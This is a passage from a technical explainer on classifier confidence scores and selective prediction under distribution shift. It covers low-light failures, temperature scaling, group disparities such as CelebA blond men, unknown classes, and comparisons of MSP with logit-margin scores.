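| Strongest motion blur | 93% | 7 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Medium low light | 92% | 8 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Strongest low light | 22% | 78 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

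Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones well in nearly every condition except the strongest low light, which reduced brightness to 15% and added noise. In that condition, accuracy fell by 77 percentage points, to about the level of guessing among four dishes, while the average token probability fell by less than 6 points. Token probability had a failure AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.75), so it may have been no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

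SmolVLM failed in the same condition, with accuracy falling from 97% to 42% and failure AUROC from 0.77 to 0.54. This is the noise problem from the invented example, with far more errors. Confidence stays high and no longer distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, so changing the cut-off would not help much.

The collapse in low light is the most reliable result, because that condition has plenty of both right and wrong answers. The high figures elsewhere are based on very few errors. On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL made one mistake in about a hundred, so a failure AUROC of 0.92 means that roughly 91 of 99 right answers had higher confidence than that one wrong answer. Ferdous gives an interval of 0.86 to 0.97 from resampling the same answers, but this can't show how confident the model would have been in a different mistake, so the true uncertainty is much larger.

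He also describes stated confidence as nearly useless, but its failure AUROC under the strongest low-light corruption was 0.68 (interval 0.54 to 0.80). That is slightly higher than the AUROC for token probability, though the intervals overlap too much to call either score better there.

### When a clean temperature makes things worse

Ferdous also fitted a temperature on clean photographs and applied it to the damaged ones. ECE fell in most conditions, for example from 10.7% to 0.2% with mild JPEG compression, but it rose from 65.0% to 75.6% in the most severe low-light condition.

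He attributes this to the confidence being nearly constant, since rescaling can't add information that a signal lacks. That explains why temperature scaling could not improve the ranking, but not why ECE got worse. A nearly constant confidence of 0.87 would have been well calibrated on the dark images if the temperature had lowered it to 0.22.

The direction of the adjustment explains the result better. On clean photographs the model was underconfident, with a stated confidence of about 0.90 and an accuracy of 99%, so the fitted temperature of 0.50 raised its confidence. A temperature of 0.50 squares the odds, which turns 0.90 into 0.99, close to the clean accuracy. In the dark, confidence was 0.87 and accuracy was 22%, which matches the starting ECE of 65.0%. The same adjustment raises that confidence to 0.98, so the error should be about 76%, almost exactly what Ferdous measured.

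The 2019 finding that a temperature fitted on clean images still helps on damaged ones may not hold for every classifier. It can help when the classifier is overconfident on clean images, because the fitted temperature is above 1 and lowers confidence on all images. When the classifier is underconfident on clean images, the temperature is below 1 and raises confidence on all images, including those so badly damaged that confidence was already too high. Several of the accurate ImageNet networks in the earlier surveys were underconfident on clean images. For those networks, calibrating on clean images could let more wrong labels pass a fixed confidence cut-off when images are degraded.

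### Recalibrating on damaged images

One remedy is to include damaged images when fitting the calibration. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) describes a simple way to do this without retraining the network or using its internal features.

1. Take the labelled calibration images and make several copies of the set.
2. Damage each copy with one known kind of corruption, more strongly from copy to copy.
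3. Either fit the calibration to all the copies together, or use unlabelled images from the new conditions to choose the copy that resembles them best and fit to that one.

The paper reports lower calibration error on artificially corrupted images, naturally shifted images and images from other domains, even though the calibration images had only one kind of damage.

Fitting one temperature to all the copies together produces a compromise. In the two-class example, sharp photographs needed a temperature of 1.5 and blurred ones about 5.2, and fitting to equal numbers of both gives about 2.2. The classifier labels 90% of the sharp photographs correctly, but their MSP is now 0.82, which makes it underconfident by 8 points. It labels 60% of the blurred ones correctly with an MSP of 0.72, so its overconfidence on them falls from 20 points to 12.

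Choosing a matching copy avoids the compromise if all incoming images have similar damage. It may also improve selection, which a single temperature can't do when there are two classes. Suppose a sharp photograph has an MSP of 0.78 and a blurred one has 0.80, with temperatures fitted on clean images. If separate calibration lowers the blurred photograph to 0.60, the system will rank the sharp one first, as it should. The gain comes from knowing which photograph is blurred. Among photographs with the same damage, the ranking changes little or not at all.

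Adjusting the threshold for each class also needs no retraining. Octadion and colleagues' method does this for classes without calibration images, and it raised the hit rate of the worst such class by 5.8 percentage points on clean ImageNet images. On corrupted images, with thresholds still based on clean ones, the average gain was 0.3 points. Corruption lowered accuracy and confidence overall, which small differences between class thresholds can't correct.

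Other methods try to improve the score itself. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) notes that most work on selective classification assumes the same conditions in training and use. It proposes scores that handle damaged images and unknown classes without extra training. But Canary, the feature-based score described earlier, improved excess AURC by less than one percentage point on all three networks compared there, too little to offset a drop in accuracy like the ResNet-50's 22 points at severity 2.

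For damage that is easy to recognise, checking the image may work better than any adjustment to the confidence. Ferdous recommends testing for severe underexposure before the photograph reaches the model. A brightness check doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can reject a dark photograph even when the token probability is high. Each check detects only the kind of damage it was built for, and setting a confidence cut-off for the images that pass still requires labelled examples taken in similar conditions.

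## Tests on new data sources, groups and unknown classes

A brightness check can catch a photograph taken in the dark, but many shifts don't visibly degrade the image. A sharp, well-lit picture may come from a new source, belong to a group the classifier handles badly, or show something outside its list of classes.

### A second ImageNet test set and a new hospital

ImageNetV2 is a second ImageNet test set that researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. The ResNet-50 from the corruption tests labels 80.8% of the original images correctly, but 69.8% of the new ones. Cattelan and Silva measured how many of the new images the model could label while getting 80.8% of those labels right. The last row of the table follows from the two accuracies.

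| Ranking | Share of ImageNetV2 kept at 80.8% accuracy |
|---|---|
| MSP | 76.2% |
| MSP, T fitted for AURC on the original images | 76.2% |
| Normalised maximum logit | 78.7% |
| Perfect order | 86.3% |

For every 1,000 new photographs, the system can accept about 20 more correct labels with the normalised maximum logit than with MSP. Tuning the temperature gives no further gain on these photographs, although it raised coverage by 3.6 points at severity 2 of ImageNet-C.

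Cattelan and Silva tuned every score on original ImageNet images only. Across their 84 networks, those that gained most from the normalised maximum logit on the original test set also gained most on ImageNetV2, and by similar amounts. When each network used that score, or MSP where the score gave no gain, NAURCs on the two test sets were almost linearly related, with a correlation of 0.98. Results on the original images were therefore useful for choosing a score and a network, but not for estimating the risk on new images, since every network had a worse NAURC on ImageNetV2.

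ImageNetV2 is a mild test because its collectors tried to reproduce ImageNet's original collection conditions. The shift is larger in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer, because its training and test images come from different hospital systems. Rabanser and Papernot found that selective accuracy fell further below the perfect-order curve at the new hospital. As with their CIFAR-10-C result, the wider gap could come from a worse ranking, more errors, or both. They suggest a separate check to detect shift, in addition to methods that withstand it.

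Camelyon17 also shows the limits of changing the formula. It has only two classes, tumour and no tumour, so MSP, negative entropy and the logit margin all rank the images in the same order at any temperature. P-norm normalisation fails completely. If the two logits differ by d, centring turns them into d/2 and −d/2, and the score becomes

$$\frac{d/2}{\left(2\,(d/2)^p\right)^{1/p}} = 2^{-1/p}$$

With p = 5, this is 0.87 for any d, so every image gets the same score. A hospital with a yes-or-no classifier that ranks badly would need a score that uses other information, such as the network's features or the outputs of an ensemble.

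### When rejecting images hurts one group

A system can also appear to work well on average while failing a particular group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) covers five datasets in which networks tend to rely on a misleading clue. In one of them, CelebA, a ResNet-50 had to sort celebrity photographs into blond and not blond. Blond hair correlates with being female in these photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

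When the system rejected more of its least confident predictions, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on blond men started below 50% and fell further. Within this group, the system's more confident predictions were more likely to be wrong.

To explain this, Jones and colleagues put right and wrong predictions on one scale. For a classifier with two classes and an MSP of p, let

$$m = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

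with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. This is half the logit margin with a sign attached. A confident correct prediction lies far to the right of zero, a confident mistake lies far to the left, and doubtful predictions of both kinds lie in the middle. A cut-off τ removes everything between −τ and τ, so the accuracy that remains is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(m \ge \tau)}{P(m \ge \tau) + P(m \le -\tau)}$$

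Suppose that m is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups. The large group has 95% of the images and a mean of 1. The small group has the other 5% and a mean of −0.25. Cut-offs of τ = 1 and τ = 2 correspond to MSPs of 0.88 and 0.98.

| | Accept all | MSP at least 0.88 | MSP at least 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Accuracy, large group | 84% | 96% | 99% |
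| Accuracy, small group | 40% | 32% | 23% |
| Coverage, large group | 100% | 52% | 16% |
| Coverage, small group | 100% | 33% | 5% |

Raising the cut-off removes the middle of each curve and leaves the two tails. The small group's curve is centred on the wrong side of zero, so its left tail, which contains the confident mistakes, is larger than its right, and the imbalance grows as the cut-off rises. The average does not show this because the small group contributes so few images.

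Jones and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the distribution of m is symmetric and the logarithm of its cumulative distribution is concave for values up to the mean, as it is for a bell curve. If accuracy starts at 50% or more, it rises steadily with the cut-off, and if it starts lower, it falls steadily. CelebA fits this pattern. In two of the other datasets, the worst group's accuracy started above 50% and rose at first, then fell as the system rejected more inputs. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because their distributions were skewed to the left.

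A group can fall further behind even when its accuracy improves. If the small group's curve were centred at +0.25, the first cut-off would raise its accuracy from 60% to 68%, but the gap with the large group would grow from 24 to 27 points. Jones and colleagues saw this in MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst.

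To test whether the worst group does badly simply because it has more errors, Jones and colleagues compared MSP with a reference that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random without regard to group. In the table's example, with the cut-off at 0.88, the reference would give the small group an accuracy of 68% instead of 32%, and the average would still be 94%. The reference can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which predictions are wrong, but comparing MSP with it shows how much of the disparity comes from the confidence score. On all five datasets, MSP did worse than the reference for the worst group. Confidence from Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

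In the medical dataset, the task was to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. The network tended to misclassify patients who had the fluid but no tube or other device. These errors matter because these patients' illness may have gone untreated. Jones and colleagues deliberately strengthened the clue by choosing training images in which the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of cases, so the effect could be smaller in an ordinary hospital.

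Changing the temperature can't help on CelebA or the X-rays, which also have only two classes. Retraining with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) did help. This method minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Networks trained this way had similar accuracy across groups before any rejection, and the worst group's accuracy then rose as coverage fell. The method needs group labels for the training images, but not for the images the network later classifies.

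Even with group DRO, accuracy dropped for two MultiNLI groups when the system accepted fewer than 1% of their examples. Jones and colleagues read the 20 examples with the highest confidence from these groups and found that 17 had the wrong label in the dataset. At very low coverage, wrong labels may therefore make the confidence score look worse than it is.

### Classes the network has never seen

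A classifier trained on cats, dogs and foxes will mislabel any photograph of a badger, so every badger the system accepts adds an error. If it receives 900 images of known animals and 100 of badgers, and labels 90% of the known animals correctly, its accuracy at full coverage is 81%. It can reach 90% only by rejecting some images.

MSP may not help to reject them, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the MSP. Suppose the badger gets logits of −1 for cat, −6 for dog and −7 for fox. All three are low, which might mean that the picture looks like none of these animals. But the MSP is 0.99, the same as for logits of 9, 4 and 3. The logit margin is also the same in both cases, at 5. Only the maximum logit differs, at −1 in the first case and 9 in the second.

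The maximum logit may not reliably detect unknown classes. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss. Training therefore doesn't require low logits to indicate an unfamiliar image. Whether they do depends on the network, so each network has to be tested.

The size of the features also affects confidence. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus an offset. If we ignore the offsets, doubling every feature doubles every gap between logits. For the cat photograph in the first section, the gaps would grow from 2 and 3 to 4 and 6, and the MSP would rise from 0.84 to 0.98. An unfamiliar image with unusually large features can therefore get a confidence near 1 even if those features point only slightly towards one class.

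### Detecting strangers is a different task from catching errors

Many researchers treat unknown classes as a separate problem, out-of-distribution detection. They test whether a score separates images of known classes from images of unknown classes, and ignore whether the classifier labels the images of known classes correctly.

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun show that a score can detect unknown classes well but filter errors poorly. They mixed ImageNet images with images of other classes and gave them to EVA, a large vision transformer with an accuracy of 88.8% on ImageNet. ViM, a score designed for out-of-distribution detection, measures how far an image's features depart from the main directions of variation in familiar images. It detected unknown classes with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.77 for the logit margin. But as the system rejected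 more images, the selective risk kept falling with the logit margin and rose with ViM, because ViM gave high confidence scores to many known images that EVA had mislabelled.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make the same complaint about the whole field. They add that "outlier" has no clear meaning for many shifts. If a network has learned "ape" from some species and is then given an image of another, the image is new in one sense, but "ape" is still the right label, and rejecting the image as unusual would discard it.

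They therefore tested scores from several research traditions on one task, catching the classifier's errors, with AURC as the main measure. The tests covered four kinds of change:

- new varieties of known classes, or known classes in new settings, including Camelyon17 and iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs
- the standard corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100
- unknown classes similar to the known ones, such as CIFAR-100 images given to a CIFAR-10 classifier
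- unknown classes from a quite different setting, such as house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles

The candidates included MSP, entropy, the maximum logit, Deep Gamblers, several versions of Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image, a second network trained to estimate the probability of the true class, and a feature distance that had done very well at detecting unknown classes. MSP performed best overall.

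This is a strong argument for MSP as a baseline, because the rivals included methods that need retraining or many times the computation, and their inventors had often tested them on only one kind of failure. "Overall" refers to an average over many tests, so MSP may not have been the best on every one. Rabanser and Papernot cited the study in 2025 as their reason for including MSP, which they described as often hard to beat in practice.

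### Two margin scores

Liang and colleagues reached a less favourable view of MSP. They recommend two scores, both based on the lead of the top class over the runner-up. One is the logit margin itself, which they call the confidence margin. The other, the geometric margin, first divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector:

$$d_k = \frac{\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{f}(x) + b_k}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_k \rVert}, \qquad \text{geometric margin} = d_{(1)} - d_{(2)}$$

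Here $\mathbf{f}(x)$ is the list of features for image x, and $\mathbf{w}_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and offset for class k. Each $d_k$ is the signed distance from the image's features to the surface on which the logit of class k is zero, and $d_{(1)}$ and $d_{(2)}$ are the two largest of these distances.

Dividing each logit by its class's weight length can change which class ranks first. If cat has a logit of 4 and a weight length of 2, and dog has a logit of 2 and a weight length of 0.8, the distances are 2 for cat and 2.5 for dog. The classifier still predicts cat, but the geometric margin measures dog's lead over cat. The logit margin avoids this problem, and the two scores gave similar results in most of the experiments.

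Liang and colleagues motivate the margins with an invented problem. Four classes form round clouds of points, one in each quarter of a plane, and the two axes are the class boundaries. Two points show how the scores differ.

| Point | Distance to nearest boundary | MSP | Logit margin | True chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.96 |

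MSP ranks the first point higher because that point is far from two of the other classes, even though it is very close to the boundary with the third. The logit margin correctly ranks the second point higher.

They blame the softmax, because multiplying all the logits by a constant changes how it ranks the points, and they say no constant is a natural choice. But their own example has a natural choice, because dividing the logits by 0.15, the variance of each cloud, makes the softmax values equal to the true probabilities. MSP then ranks the points as well as any score can. This division is the same as multiplying by about 6.7, and the largest of the four multipliers they tried was 4. Their example therefore shows what happens when MSP is underconfident, which Cattelan and Silva also linked to poor rankings on ImageNet. The objection is stronger for real networks, where no single temperature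 gives the true probabilities.

### Results on mixed test sets

In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues tested four accurate ImageNet networks from a public library on the 50,000 ordinary validation images, then added corrupted copies, 17,256 photographs of unknown classes, or both. Each cell below gives the AURC in per cent, first for MSP and then for the logit margin. The last column averages the selective risk only over coverages up to 10%, where the system accepts only the predictions it ranks as most confident.

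| Network | Known classes, all coverages | With unknown classes, all coverages | With unknown classes, coverage up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 3.38 / 2.39 | 12.6 / 11.7 | 13.1 / 1.04 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.66 / 3.02 | 11.4 / 11.8 | 5.86 / 0.58 |
| ResNeXt | 4.11 / 3.17 | 12.9 / 12.8 | 7.44 / 0.59 |
| VOLO | 3.72 / 3.44 | 12.7 / 13.3 | 2.54 / 1.30 |

The last column gives the strongest evidence for the margin. At coverage of 10% or less, about one in eight of EVA's accepted predictions is wrong with MSP, compared with about one in a hundred with the margin. This difference matters to anyone who needs very low risk and can accept low coverage.

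The results over all coverages are more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. With unknown classes present, MSP has the lower AURC on ConvNeXt and VOLO. On ResNeXt, the maximum logit beats both, with an AURC of 11.9. On EVA, a score based on the distance to the nearest familiar images reaches 10.8, although Liang and colleagues had chosen the number of neighbours that worked best in their tests. Much of each AURC in that column is unavoidable. About 34% of the images in EVA's mixture must get a wrong label, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 6.6.

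A score could handle unknown classes badly and still do well on their combined test of every kind of image, because fewer than 2% of the images show unknown classes. About 93% are corrupted, because the test includes 19 corrupted copies of each validation image.

On iWildCam images from both old and new camera locations, MSP and the logit margin had nearly equal AURCs of 10.1 and 10.0, respectively. MSP had a lower average risk at coverages up to 10% (1.38% against 1.84%), so the margin's large advantage at low coverage on ImageNet doesn't extend to every classifier.

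### Why the two studies favour different scores

Jaeger and colleagues found MSP the best score overall, while Liang and colleagues found that margins often beat it. Their test mixtures differ. When Jaeger and colleagues tested unknown classes, they removed the known images that the classifier had mislabelled, so that the result would depend only on how well a score separated unknown images from correct predictions. Liang and colleagues kept those errors, which make up about a quarter of all errors in EVA's mixture with unknown classes.

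But the mixtures can't be the main explanation, because the margin already beats MSP on all four ImageNet networks when every image is ordinary. A simpler explanation is that Jaeger and colleagues did not test the logit margin. MSP beat the scores they did test, and the two studies' results match for most of those scores. Liang and colleagues also found that the maximum logit and the scores designed for unknown classes were usually poor at catching errors.

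The choice of networks probably matters too. Liang and colleagues used highly accurate public ImageNet models, and Cattelan and Silva found that MSP often leaves room for improvement on such models. Jaeger and colleagues ran most of their tests on smaller datasets. Testing the logit margin on their networks would show how much of the disagreement remains.

Liang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison did not include MSP with a temperature tuned for ranking. In the survey of 84 networks, that tuning improved NAURC slightly more on average than the plain logit margin did. Some of the margin's lead over MSP may therefore come from a poor choice of temperature for MSP, although the margin has the practical advantage of not needing one.
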